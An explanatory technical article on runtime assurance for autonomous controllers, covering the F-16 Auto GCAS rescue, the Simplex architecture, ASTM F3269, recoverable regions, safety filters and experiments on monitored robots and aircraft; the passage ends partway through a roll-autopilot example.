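# Safety monitors for autonomous controllers: when to trust them, and how they can switch off a controller that was working

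## What is a safety monitor, and what does it supervise?

A safety monitor checks an autonomous controller, or the machine it steers, while the machine is running. When the checks indicate danger, the monitor switches control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified more thoroughly. Designers have put such monitors on aircraft, spacecraft, cars and robots, usually because they want the performance of a controller that nobody has managed to prove safe. Engineers call this practice runtime assurance, and they use it instead of, or alongside, proving the controller safe before use.

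Since late 2014, the US Air Force's F-16 fighters have carried a monitor of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). On 5 May 2016 a student pilot was training over Arizona while his instructor flew a second jet. The student passed out in a turn that reached 8.4 g (8.4 times the force of gravity), according to The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016). His jet dived from 17,000 feet in full afterburner and was soon pointing 55 degrees below the horizon at more than 600 knots. The instructor radioed "recover" three times. At about 8,700 feet Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up at 5 g. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) puts the recovery at less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

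The student woke up partway through. In *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit quotes him recalling that he heard his instructor's voice, was confused for about a second, saw the ground and pulled. The system had already started the recovery, and his pull added to it, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers. Normally, the system gives control back to the pilot once the aircraft is on a safe path, as Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery*.

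The pilot was the monitored controller, meaning the controller under supervision. The safety monitor was a program that kept comparing the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain profile from onboard elevation data. The fallback controller, which takes over when the monitor intervenes, was an autopilot that could do little more than fly one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a pull. It could not move the throttle, as The Aviationist points out, so it had to work with whatever power setting the unconscious pilot had left. A takeover is the moment when the monitor overrides the monitored controller's command.

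### The parts of a monitored system

ASTM International's standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), describes this arrangement for aviation. It surrounds the monitored controller with an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more fallbacks.

ASTM calls the monitored controller the "complex function", while research papers mostly use the terms "advanced controller" or "primary controller". The word "complex" is slightly misleading, because it covers any function that has not gone through the accepted aviation design process, whatever its inner workings. A simple automotive part with no development records qualifies, as does a neural network. ASTM calls such a function "unassured". A part is "assured" when there is enough evidence that its makers met an acceptable level of rigour, and everything in the architecture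 except the monitored controller has to be assured. A human can take the place of the controller, as in the F-16, or of the fallback.

The input manager receives sensor data, some of it from unassured sources, and passes on only what the other assured parts may rely on. It can check independently measured quantities against a known model of how they vary together. If the altimeter shows a steady climb while the satellite position shows a descent, for example, something is broken. These checks matter because the controller and monitor often read the same sensors, so one bad sensor can make both fail at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Hobbs and colleagues give an F-16 example in which a failed navigation unit leads the recovery system to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS runs hardware and software integrity tests to guard against such single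 failures.

The safety monitor evaluates the controller, the surrounding machine or both, and selects whether the controller or a fallback is in command. ASTM calls the surrounding machine the "larger system", which may be a whole aircraft or one of its subsystems. The monitor uses two sets of limits. The outer limits are the predefined bounds, and the whole arrangement has failed if the machine crosses them. The trigger threshold lies inside these bounds, and crossing it starts a takeover by the fallback. Where the threshold should be set depends on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe.

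The monitor selects one source of commands, and the switch passes only that source's commands to the machine. When several monitors or fallbacks require different actions, an arbitration rule decides which prevails. *ASTM F3269*, an account by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the group that drafted the standard's 2021 edition, explains that the group placed this rule inside the monitor so that the switch always gets an unambiguous instruction.

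The last part is the fallback, which ASTM calls the "recovery function". It may end the flight safely or keep the aircraft working with less capability. A design with graceful degradation gives up functions in steps, so that a fault removes no more capability than necessary.

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the assured parts must meet the same standard the controller would have had to meet by itself. If the controller's job calls for level A, the highest design assurance level in aviation, then the monitor, the switch and the fallback need level A too. Verification still takes less effort because these parts are simpler. A monitor that only has to keep an aircraft from hitting the ground is easier to verify than an autopilot that also has to fly well.

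The controller also needs a working monitor and a suitable fallback in every condition where it operates. Coverage is the set of operating conditions that have both. To establish it, the designer lists the conditions in which the controller should operate, such as its range of speeds, and checks for each one whether some monitor could detect misbehaviour and whether some fallback could then hold the machine in a safe state. If either is missing, the designer must build it or forbid the controller to operate in that condition.

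### One control cycle

An appendix to the standard describes a light aircraft whose machine-learning autopilot keeps adapting in flight. Mike Vukas of the US Federal Aviation Administration contributed the example. One pass through the aircraft's control loop would run roughly like this.

Sensors report the aircraft's attitude, speed and height. The input manager checks the readings and forwards the ones that hold up; write x for the resulting estimate of the aircraft's state. The learned autopilot computes the command it wants, which Hobbs and colleagues write as u_des, for "desired". The fallback computes its own command, u_b, and in the usual design it does so all the time, so that an answer is ready if the monitor needs one. The monitor then tests x, and in some designs u_des as well, against its trigger threshold. The switch sends out the actual command:

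u_act = u_des if the test passes, and u_act = u_b if it fails.

The control surfaces move, the aircraft responds, and the sensors take new readings. In some of Hobbs and colleagues' simulated examples, this loop repeats every tenth of a second. Other designs compute and send the safe command nearest to u_des instead of switching abruptly between two controllers. In Vukas's example, the human pilot is a second fallback and can disengage the autopilot or take the yoke.

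The aircraft keeps moving while each step takes place. The 2017 edition of the standard split the lag into an input delay, a decision delay and a delay before the fallback begins to manoeuvre. The designer must also add the time the manoeuvre itself takes. A jet diving at 55 degrees and 650 knots loses about 900 feet of height every second, so it drops about 450 feet during half a second of processing.

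### Checking the command or checking the machine

The standard does not specify what the monitor should observe. The monitor can check the controller's output directly and block, for instance, a control input that would accelerate the aircraft hard enough to damage its structure. Or it can ignore the controller and observe only how the aircraft behaves. The German Aerospace Center did the latter in ALAADy, a study of low-altitude cargo delivery by unmanned aircraft. The ALAADy monitor enforces a geofence, a boundary on the map, and terminates the flight if the aircraft crosses it for any reason.

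Auto GCAS also monitors the machine's behaviour, and the Arizona flight shows the advantage of this approach. The predicted collision is the same whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted, so the designers did not need to model pilot behaviour. The drawback is delay, because the monitor can detect a bad command only after it has begun to move the machine, or once a prediction shows where it will lead. A monitor that checks the command itself can act earlier, but someone has to define what counts as a bad command.

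Some tasks are easy to supervise. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of sorting a list. The system runs a fast, unverified sorting program that is allowed only to rearrange items, then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the result is out of order or late, the system runs a slow, verified program instead, so the answer is always right, however bad the fast program is.

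Steering a vehicle has no such answer key, and it may be impossible to determine whether a complex controller's command is correct. Sha's solution is to check the state that the command would lead to. The system executes the command if that state would still be within the margin of stability, and rejects it if the command might lead to instability. This requirement is weaker than correctness, so a delivery drone under such a monitor could fly around without delivering anything and never trigger a takeover.

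### From Simplex to F3269

Sha's check belongs to the Simplex architecture, the direct ancestor of the ASTM design. Simplex was first developed for factories where people feared that changing the control software would stop production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose line manager refused a proven process improvement because the last change to the control code had done so. The standard protection against computer faults was to run copies of a program on several machines and take the majority output, but this did not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the copies, the new version is outvoted, and if they upgrade a majority, a bug in the new version can determine the output. Simplex avoided this problem by letting the controllers differ, as long as each met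 the same requirements, and by checking the state of the plant.

Nagarajan and colleagues credit the term to Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), though the 1995 report already uses it. The 1998 paper, *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, still presented the design as a way to change control software safely while the system runs. Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" gave the idea its slogan. Crenshaw (2008) summarises the idea as combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other. Sha's favourite real example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller can stabilise. Boeing based the secondary controller on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years.

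The US Air Force then widened the framework's scope. Nagarajan and colleagues report that Clark and co-workers at the Air Force Research Laboratory called the framework "run time assurance" in 2013, and that a 2015 study by Schierman and co-workers extended it from the inner control loop to guidance, flight management and fleet mission planning.

ASTM published the first edition of F3269 in 2017. It covered software functions and algorithms, and assumed that the monitor tracks the state of the vehicle. The 2021 revision also covers hardware, and allows the monitor to examine the controller, the machine, or both. It drops "unmanned" from the title, which is now *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. ASTM's catalogue still listed the 2021 text as the active edition in March 2026.

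### Why learned controllers need monitors

Under conventional certification, a developer must write down requirements, trace the software back to them, test each one and show that the software does nothing unintended. A neural network is hard to certify this way because its behaviour comes from many numbers set during training, and no particular number implements a particular requirement.

Testing alone cannot show that a controller is safe enough. Commercial aviation expects the worst failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to accumulate that many. Researchers have proved properties of some neural controllers, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that these systems are often too complex and changeable for rigorous guarantees. A monitor avoids this problem because its verification does not depend on what is inside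 the controller, so engineers can retrain the network without verifying the monitor again.

Demand for safety monitors has grown as vehicles and drones increasingly incorporate foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind today's chatbots. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the vehicle around it behaves safely. It proposes a design that includes a Simplex layer with a learned controller, a runtime monitor and a verified safe controller. The paper is a research agenda and reports no trial of the whole design, but it shows how little the basic plan has changed since the 1990s.

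The quality of the controller still matters. Hobbs and colleagues see runtime assurance as adding to some existing confidence in the controller, not replacing it. Their guarantees apply to a mathematical model of the machine, and no longer hold if the real machine differs too much from it. A controller that repeatedly triggers takeovers leaves its owner with little more than the fallback. The 2017 edition of F3269 treated repeated takeovers in one mission as a possible sign that the controller was not working properly.

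### Four possible outcomes

We call a controller sound if, starting from the present state, it would keep the system safe without intervention. There are four cases, depending on whether the controller is sound and whether the monitor takes over.

| | Monitor takes over | Monitor leaves the controller in charge |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller was heading into danger** | Right takeover | Missed hazard |
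| **Controller was sound** | Wrongful takeover | Rightly left alone |

A missed hazard is a false negative, and a wrongful takeover is a false positive. Statisticians call a false positive a Type I error and a false negative a Type II error. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby, who analysed the reliability of monitored systems, reverse the numbering. They call a missed hazard a Type 1 failure and a wrongful takeover a Type 2 failure.

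The two errors are rarely equally serious. Reopening a lift door when nobody is in the way wastes a few seconds, but closing it on a passenger may injure them, so Hobbs and colleagues would accept many false alarms there. They would tolerate very few in a fighter jet, because an unnecessary recovery interrupts the mission. A monitor can avoid every wrongful takeover by never acting, or avoid most missed hazards by acting at the faintest sign of trouble. A good monitor combines safety with high permissiveness, which is the share of the controller's safe behaviour that the monitor lets through.

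Filling in the table for a real event is hard because once the monitor has taken over, nobody sees what the controller would have done. In Arizona, the instructor could not tell at first whether the system or the student had pulled the jet out of its dive, and he found out only from the cockpit recording after the mission. The student did wake up and pull. He would probably have been too late without the system, since Shapiro puts the time he had left at under four seconds, but this is a persuasive calculation and cannot be observed.

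## How does a monitor decide when to take over?

Auto GCAS took over the Arizona jet while it was still thousands of feet above the desert. The system acted on a prediction, because once a diving jet is close to the ground, it may be too late for any manoeuvre to save it. Moving machines have inertia, so a controller can make an accident unavoidable well before it happens.

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car still meets the requirement "do not hit the wall", but its brakes cannot stop it in time. A monitor that took over only after the requirement failed would be too late to prevent the crash. Engineers call the set of states that currently meet the requirement the constraint set. The recoverable region is a smaller set inside it, and its size depends on the fallback. A car too close to the wall to stop may still have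 room to swerve, so a fallback that can steer and brake has a larger recoverable region than one that can only brake.

The switching rule of the Simplex architecture follows from this. Write R for the recoverable region and δ for the time until the monitor's next check. Until that check the monitored controller is in command and the monitor can do nothing. If every state the machine could reach in that time lies in R, the fallback will still be able to rescue the machine at the next check, and the monitor can safely leave the controller in charge. If even one of those states lies outside R, the next check may come too late, so the monitor has to act now:

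u_act = u_des if Reach(x, u_des, δ) ⊆ R, and u_act = u_b otherwise.

Here Reach(x, u_des, δ) is the set of states the machine could pass through before the next check, starting from state x under the controller's command u_des. The sign ⊆ means the whole set lies inside R. The fallback's command is u_b.

A machine that starts in R stays there as long as the monitor applies this rule. In each cycle, either the controller's command keeps the machine in R, or the fallback takes over from a state in R. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two properties R needs for this argument to work. R must contain no unsafe state, and the fallback, started anywhere in R, must keep the machine there. The argument holds for any controller, even one that issues commands at random.

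### The rule applied to a braking robot

Suppose a robot is driving at 10 m/s towards an obstacle. A takeover takes effect after 0.2 seconds, during which the controller may still be accelerating the robot at 2 m/s². The fallback then brakes at 5 m/s².

During the delay the robot covers 10 × 0.2 + ½ × 2 × 0.2² = 2.04 m, and its speed rises to 10.4 m/s. Braking from speed v at a deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, which here is 10.4²/10, or about 10.8 m. The monitor therefore has to start the takeover when the obstacle is about 12.9 m away, while the robot is still more than a second from a collision.

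The figure of 5 m/s² is for a dry road. A designer unsure of the weather might assume 3 m/s², which is realistic for a wet one. The braking distance becomes 10.4²/6, or about 18.0 m, and the threshold rises to about 20.1 m. On a dry road, this monitor acts about 7 m too early. If the controller was going to brake at 16 m, with several metres to spare, the monitor takes over before it can. This is a wrongful takeover, even though the sensors, the arithmetic and the monitor all worked as intended.

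The more cautious wet-road monitor also holds the robot to lower speeds. At 12.9 m from the obstacle, it allows only about 7.8 m/s, while the dry-road monitor allows 10 m/s.

The opposite mistake, assuming a dry road when the road is wet, is worse. The monitor acts at 12.9 m, the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², and the robot hits the obstacle at about 6.6 m/s. Most designers will therefore accept the early takeovers, unless the robot can measure its grip.

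Road grip is not the only cautious assumption in the example. The monitor also allowed for the controller accelerating throughout the delay. If the controller was in fact holding a steady speed, 12.0 m would have been enough. A monitor that reads the controller's command can use the actual acceleration in its calculation, but one that only observes the robot has to assume the worst. Each unknown quantity gets its worst plausible value, and the margins add up. (Wrongful takeovers have other causes too, such as faulty sensors, but this one is present even when everything works.)

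### Computing the recoverable region

If we ignore the delay, the robot can stop in time when v² ≤ 2ad, where d is the distance to the obstacle, so this formula defines its recoverable region. An aircraft's state has many more variables and it moves along curved paths, so there is usually no such formula, and engineers have to find a region by other means.

One of these is a Lyapunov function V. It gives each state a number, somewhat like the energy of a swinging pendulum, and this number keeps falling while the fallback is in control. A machine that starts with V at or below some value c therefore stays in the set of states where V ≤ c, called a sublevel set of V. If every state in this set meets the safety requirement, the set can serve as R.

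Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a damped weight on a spring, whose position x₁ and velocity x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. The function V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂² decreases along every path, and the states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse inside the square of permitted states, filling about 69% of it. Recovery is impossible from some of the states outside the ellipse, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that the ellipse is not the largest safe set in the square. A monitor that used the ellipse as R would sometimes take over in states that the fallback could have handled.

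A barrier certificate requires less of the fallback than a Lyapunov function does, because the machine can keep moving inside the region and never has to settle down. The certificate is a function h that is zero or more inside the region and negative in every unsafe state. The designer must show that h never falls below zero under the fallback, for instance by checking that h is not decreasing anywhere on the boundary, where h = 0. Neither a barrier certificate nor a Lyapunov function is easy to find. When the equations of motion are polynomials, a computer can search for one automatically, but the search takes a moderate to large amount of computation.

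A designer can use reachability analysis to find R without searching for a clever function. The designer starts from a set of states and computes, step by step, every state the machine could enter under the fallback. If further steps add no new states and none of the collected states is unsafe, the collection can serve as R.

Computers can rarely calculate these sets exactly. For machines that combine continuous motion with discrete modes, Maderbacher and colleagues note that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Practical tools enclose the true set in a simple shape such as a box. If the box contains no unsafe state, neither does the set inside it, so the method is sound. But a box drawn round a curved set also includes states that the machine could never enter, and the next step of the calculation starts from the whole box, so the error grows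 with each step. Specialists call this the wrapping effect. Once the box includes an unsafe state, the proof fails, and the designer has to leave the starting states out of R even if the fallback would have kept the machine safe.

As with the wet road, the monitor takes over too soon, because overestimating where the fallback might go makes the region where it can be trusted look smaller than it is.

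### Checking a backup plan at every step

The monitor can check by simulation whether the machine could still recover after the next command, without computing the whole region. It predicts the state that the command would lead to, simulates the fallback from there, and accepts the command if the simulated path stays safe and ends in a state where the machine can remain safely for ever. Hobbs and colleagues call the set of these final states a backup set. For a car it could be a standstill at the roadside, for an aeroplane a holding circle, and for a spacecraft a family of safe orbits. The backup set can be small and easy to verify, because the monitor also accepts commands that lead to any state from which the fallback can safely reach the set.

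Auto GCAS takes a similar approach, comparing the path of its own recovery manoeuvre with the terrain. Simulation also copes well with change, because the monitor can update it when an obstacle moves, whereas a region computed in advance might need recomputing. But predictions become less accurate the further ahead they run, and the monitor has to finish each one within the control cycle.

In the designs described so far, engineers verify the fallback controller beforehand. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical machines). Its fallback is a planner that proposes a sequence of commands. The monitor checks each proposal before relying on it, so the planner can be a neural network and can make mistakes.

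In one cycle, the braking robot's controller might propose to accelerate. The planner makes that command the first step of a plan, then adds commands to brake to a standstill and stay there. The monitor simulates the whole plan, allowing for every disturbance in its model of the robot. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it and sends the first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check runs out of time, the monitor discards it and sends the next command from the plan it checked and stored in the previous cycle. In later cycles, it can return control to the controller as soon as a new plan passes.

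Mehmood and colleagues prove two theorems about this arrangement. The first is that if the system starts with a safe plan, and the monitor accepts only plans that are safe forever, the system stays safe whatever the controller and the planner do. This is because the monitor always has a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan.

A monitor could satisfy this theorem by rejecting every new plan, so the second theorem concerns permissiveness, which the paper calls transparency. The controller stays in command at every step if three conditions hold: each of its commands leaves at least one safe plan available, the planner always finds such a plan when there is one, and the monitor always accepts it. So if the monitor unnecessarily overrides a command that left a safe plan available, either the planner missed the plan or the monitor failed to verify it. A better planner and a faster,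 more precise check would each make such overrides rarer.

Even a perfect planner and monitor could override one kind of sound controller, the kind that adjusts to disturbances as they happen. A plan is formally defined as a fixed list of commands that must work under every possible disturbance. A controller that keeps adjusting to gusts of wind may be safe in conditions where no fixed list would be.

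In one of Mehmood and colleagues' simulations, neural networks fly fifteen F-16s from positions around a circle to the opposite side. Two of the aircraft collide when the networks fly without the monitor, but with it all fifteen cross in a roundabout-like pattern and stay 1,500 feet apart. The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the aircraft, as in the older designs, and on checks fast enough to be useful.

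In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) built a related monitor for the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car. The monitor computes a set of possible positions for the car over a short period ahead, rather than simulating a single path, given the controller's current command and the uncertainty in the car's state. It does the same for each opponent, assuming the opponent keeps its present speed and direction. If the car's set overlaps an obstacle or an opponent's set, the monitor switches to a controller designed to avoid collisions. Musau and colleagues tried the monitor with several kinds of controller, including learned ones.

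Unlike the Simplex rule, this test checks whether the current command leads towards a collision and does not directly check whether the fallback could still prevent one. The prediction therefore has to extend far enough ahead to leave the fallback room to act. If it extends too far, however, the monitor may take over from a sound controller. A car approaching a bend would eventually hit the wall if it held its present steering angle, even when the controller is about to turn the wheel. The assumption about opponents can also be wrong. A rival that swerves may cause a collision that the monitor did not predict, and one that brakes or turns away may make a takeover unnecessary.

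### Correcting the command instead of replacing it

A Simplex monitor replaces the controller's command completely. A safety filter changes the command only as much as it needs to. In every cycle it solves a small optimisation problem:

choose u from U to minimise |u − u_des|²

subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first line picks the command u closest to the controller's command u_des, out of the set U of commands that the actuators can carry out. The second line is the barrier condition. The term f(x) describes how the state x changes by itself and g(x) describes the effect of the command, so f(x) + g(x)u is the rate at which the state changes. The barrier function h is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary. Multiplying its gradient ∇h(x) by the rate of change of the state gives the rate at which h changes. The designer chooses α, a strictly increasing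 function that is zero when h is zero. The condition limits how fast h can fall, and the limit tightens as the state approaches the boundary, where h cannot fall at all.

The braking robot shows the effect. Ignoring the 0.2-second delay, a suitable barrier function is h = 10d − v², which is positive as long as the robot can stop within the distance d by braking at 5 m/s². Let α(h) = kh, where k is a constant. The barrier condition then reduces to a limit on the robot's acceleration:

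u ≤ −5 + kh/(2v).

Suppose the controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² while the robot is travelling at 10 m/s. With k = 1 per second, the filter does not change the command until the obstacle is 24 m away. At 20 m it lets the robot hold its speed but not accelerate, at 15 m it requires braking at 2.5 m/s², and at 10 m it requires the full 5 m/s². With k = 5, the filter does not intervene until 12.8 m, and then tightens the limit much faster. A switch that uses the same region and also has no delay does nothing until 10 m, then brakes as hard as it can.

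A gentle filter therefore interferes with a sound controller earlier than a switch would, but each correction is smaller. Passengers would probably prefer this, and it would probably wear the brakes less. Frequent small corrections could still be a nuisance when the controller's task requires exact movements.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists several drawbacks of filters as reasons to prefer a switch. A filter has to solve its optimisation problem within every control cycle. When the command enters the equations of motion as simply as it does above, this is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. For other machines the problem is much harder, and it is difficult to guarantee that the computer will finish on time. There may also be no solution,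 if the actuators are too weak or two safety conditions conflict, and then the filter no longer guarantees safety.

The designer also has to find a valid barrier function, which Jäger and colleagues describe as an open problem for nonlinear machines with limited actuators. An obvious choice for h, the robot's distance from the obstacle, fails because a braking command changes the speed first and the distance only later. The barrier condition would then not contain the command u, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. The function 10d − v² works because it includes the speed.

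Sources disagree somewhat about whether filters prevent or cause chattering, a rapid flicking back and forth of the command that wears out actuators. Hobbs and colleagues associate it with switches and say that filters remove it because their output varies smoothly. Jäger and colleagues count it among the faults of filters, since small fluctuations in the state near the boundary can turn the safety condition on and off repeatedly. The claims are partly compatible, because the first describes a well-designed filter acting on a well-behaved model, while the second describes what noise can do in practice. The work that Jäger and colleagues cite on this point concerns filters built on a wrong assumption about how directly the command affects h, so the problem may be narrower than they suggest. They did not run a filter on their own robot, so their experiments cannot settle the matter.

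A third possibility is to blend the two commands, giving the fallback more weight as the machine nears the boundary. This gives smooth control but is hard to prove safe, because the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the controller steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, an even mixture drives straight at it.

### Making the region less cautious

A region that is too small causes unnecessary takeovers, so several researchers have tried to enlarge it without giving up the proof. *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2023) proposes extending the region while the system runs. When the controller is about to leave the known region, the monitor tries to prove that the fallback could also recover from the new state. If the proof succeeds, the monitor adds that state to the region,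 along with the states the fallback would pass through on its way back, and no longer takes over when the controller is about to enter them. The region grows where this controller tries to go, and the designer does not have to verify states it never visits.

The 2025 paper illustrates this with a single quantity x that must stay between −3 and 8. The initial analysis proves the fallback safe for values from −1 to 2. At x = 2, the controller issues the command "up", which would take x to 4. A monitor with a fixed region would take over, even though the fallback can recover from 4. The adaptive monitor proves that it can, extends the region to 4, and lets the command through.

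When the controller later tries to reach 6, the proof fails because the fallback would keep moving up past the limit of 8. For this case, the 2025 version adds a second technique that repairs the fallback. The system searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back to the known region, finds "down, down", verifies it, and adds it to the fallback's instructions. After one more repair, the region extends from −1 to 8.

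The method also covers requirements with deadlines. In a simulation of two connected water tanks, the level in the second tank may drop below 0.12 m only if it is back up to 0.3 m within 30 time units. When a controller added no water, the monitor let it run until the last moment when the fallback could still meet the deadline.

Maderbacher and colleagues then simulated a racing car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The monitor needed many new proofs on the first lap but far fewer later, settling at around 40 per lap. Before each proof, the software enlarges the new state into a small box so that a single proof also covers neighbouring states. Over 15,000 control cycles, or about seven and a half laps, the smallest box led to 2,945 successful extensions and 123 uses of the fallback. A box four times as wide led to only 803 extensions but 268 uses of the fallback.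 A larger box is more likely to include a state that the software cannot prove safe, and the proof then fails for the whole box, including the state the controller's chosen action would have led to.

These figures show that changing a setting in the verification software can more than double the number of takeovers from the same controller. They only compare settings of the adaptive monitor, without including a monitor whose region stays fixed, so they do not measure how many takeovers the adaptation prevented.

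Computing time limits the method. On a desktop computer, the simple switching test took about 10 milliseconds and a new proof took less than a second, which is too long for many control cycles. Maderbacher and colleagues suggest that a slower system could hand control to the fallback, complete the proof in the background and use the result next time. Repair is even slower, with ten simulated laps taking 4 hours for Spielberg and 18 hours for Silverstone, so the team recommends doing repairs in a simulator before the car goes on the road.

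Jäger and colleagues do the slow calculations in advance so that the monitor has only a quick choice to make. They test this on a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path. How well a fallback can bring the robot back depends on how sharply the path bends, so they divide the range of possible bends into narrow bands and compute a region for each. A single region valid for every bend would have to allow for the worst one, much as the braking robot had to allow for a wet road. As the robot drives, the monitor checks the path ahead and combines only the regions for the upcoming bends.

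The robot also has more than one fallback. The monitor accepts a command if at least one fallback could recover from the state it would lead to. After a takeover, the monitor may pass control from one fallback to another, but only to one with a shorter worst-case recovery time, which prevents endless switching. The fallbacks are two settings of a standard path-following controller, chosen from 24 candidates. One is designed for 1.0 m/s and has the wider recoverable region, and the other is designed for 1.5 m/s.

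The first simulations reversed the controller's steering for three seconds and recorded how far the robot had strayed from its path when the monitor took over. A larger distance means that the monitor gave the controller more freedom. Each arrangement was simulated 1,000 times. Later tests injected similar faults into the real robot on circular tracks and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted the effect of the controller's command.

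| Fallbacks available | Mean distance from path at takeover (simulation) | Largest distance, real robot, predicting 0.5 s ahead | Largest distance, real robot, predicting 0.75 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider region only | 0.406 m | 0.94 m | 0.57 m |
| Faster only | 0.392 m | 0.94 m | 0.68 m |
| Both | 0.439 m | 1.11 m | 0.58 m |

In simulation, the controller could stray 8% further with both fallbacks than with the wider-region fallback alone, and 12% further than with the faster one alone, and the robot never broke the 1 m limit. The gain is modest, and the comparison with the wider-region fallback is imperfect because those runs were at a lower speed. Every run included a deliberate fault, so the simulations measured how late the monitor could safely act, which only indirectly indicates how often it would override a sound controller.

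Predicting one control cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough in the idealised simulation, but the same setting let the real robot stray by as much as 11 m, because the model left out effects such as wheel slip and slow actuators. With a prediction of 0.5 seconds, each fallback on its own kept the robot within the limit in all 86 takeovers, but with the pair, the robot exceeded it in 3 out of 43, when control passed directly to the faster fallback. Only the 0.75-second prediction kept every arrangement safe. A longer prediction makes the monitor take over earlier, so some of the freedom gained from a more precise region was given up as a safety margin for the effects missing from the model.

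The monitor also raised at least one clear false alarm, taking over for a single cycle when the robot's navigation software recalculated the route and the curve of the path appeared to jump. Estimating the curve involves a similar compromise, because averaging over a longer stretch of path makes noise in the data less likely to trigger a takeover but may miss a sharp bend.

Over 81,749 decisions on the real robot, the monitor's own calculations took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, out of a 50-millisecond control cycle. Preparation took about 100 minutes of computing for each candidate fallback.

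Finally, Jäger and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a human operator and let it drive the robot along an urban test track. The monitor predicted 0.6 seconds ahead. Over three runs, it took over about once per run, at the last sharp bend, for about a second at most. This excludes the start and end of the route, where breaks in the path data triggered the monitor. The robot never strayed more than 0.42 m from its path. Without a run in which the network took that bend unaided, we can't tell whether the monitor needed to take over there.

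## Why are some functions easier to monitor than others?

Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot was fairly easy to monitor. Even when a neural network was driving, the monitor could use the robot's position and direction to check whether it was close enough to its path. The same network would have been far harder to monitor if the requirement had been to avoid pedestrians.

The complexity of the property a monitor has to check determines how hard the monitor is to build. This is easy to confuse with the complexity of the controller, which determines how hard it would be to prove the controller safe in advance, and so how much there is to gain from a monitor. The two can vary independently, as these examples show.

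| | Safety limit is easy to check | Safety is hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple controller** | An autopilot that keeps the wings level and must not bank past 90° | A drone routine that descends straight down, which is safe only if the ground below is clear |
| **Complex controller** | A neural-network autopilot that must stay inside a geofence | A neural network that must detect pedestrians in front of a car |

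### A simple controller with a simple limit

If engineers can verify a controller directly, a monitor usually adds little. It requires a switch, more software and perhaps more sensors, any of which can fail or take control away at the wrong moment. According to Ancel et al. (2022), runtime assurance depends on a monitor that is independent of the autopilot, simpler and less likely to fail. Such a monitor is hard to build when the autopilot is only a few lines of code.

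The first edition of F3269, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), reserved the architecture for functions that would be impractical to certify conventionally. The 2021 edition also allows it for simple functions.

Cost is one reason to monitor a simple function anyway. *Initial Investigations Into Alternate Certification Approaches Using Run-Time Assurance* (Skoog and Hook, 2019), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), made this case for small private aircraft. Per mile travelled, people are about 11 times more likely to die in these aircraft than in a car. Loss of control accounts for more than 40% of the fatal accidents, and an FAA committee estimated that autopilots would halve such accidents at night and in poor visibility. But even a basic autopilot cost $20,000 to $25,000 to install in a Cessna 182, sometimes more than the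 aircraft was worth.

Cheaper autopilots already existed for experimental aircraft, but Hook, Clark and colleagues thought that fully certifying one would probably make it too expensive for private owners. Their 2016 paper, *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems*, proposes leaving the autopilot uncertified and certifying a monitor that could disconnect it and return control to the pilot. The pilot already has a licence, so the fallback needs no new certification. If one standard monitor could supervise many models of autopilot, the autopilot makers could also share the monitor's cost.

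For Skoog and Hook's report, the University of Tulsa worked out what the monitor would have to check in a deliberately simple case, an autopilot that controls only roll. The aircraft's state consists of its bank angle φ, in degrees, and its roll rate p, in degrees per second. The equations of motion are:

rate of change of φ = p

rate of change of p = u − 2p

The command u can be anything from −90 to 90 degrees per second squared, and the term −2p is the damping that slows the roll. Safety requires that the bank angle not exceed 90° in either direction.

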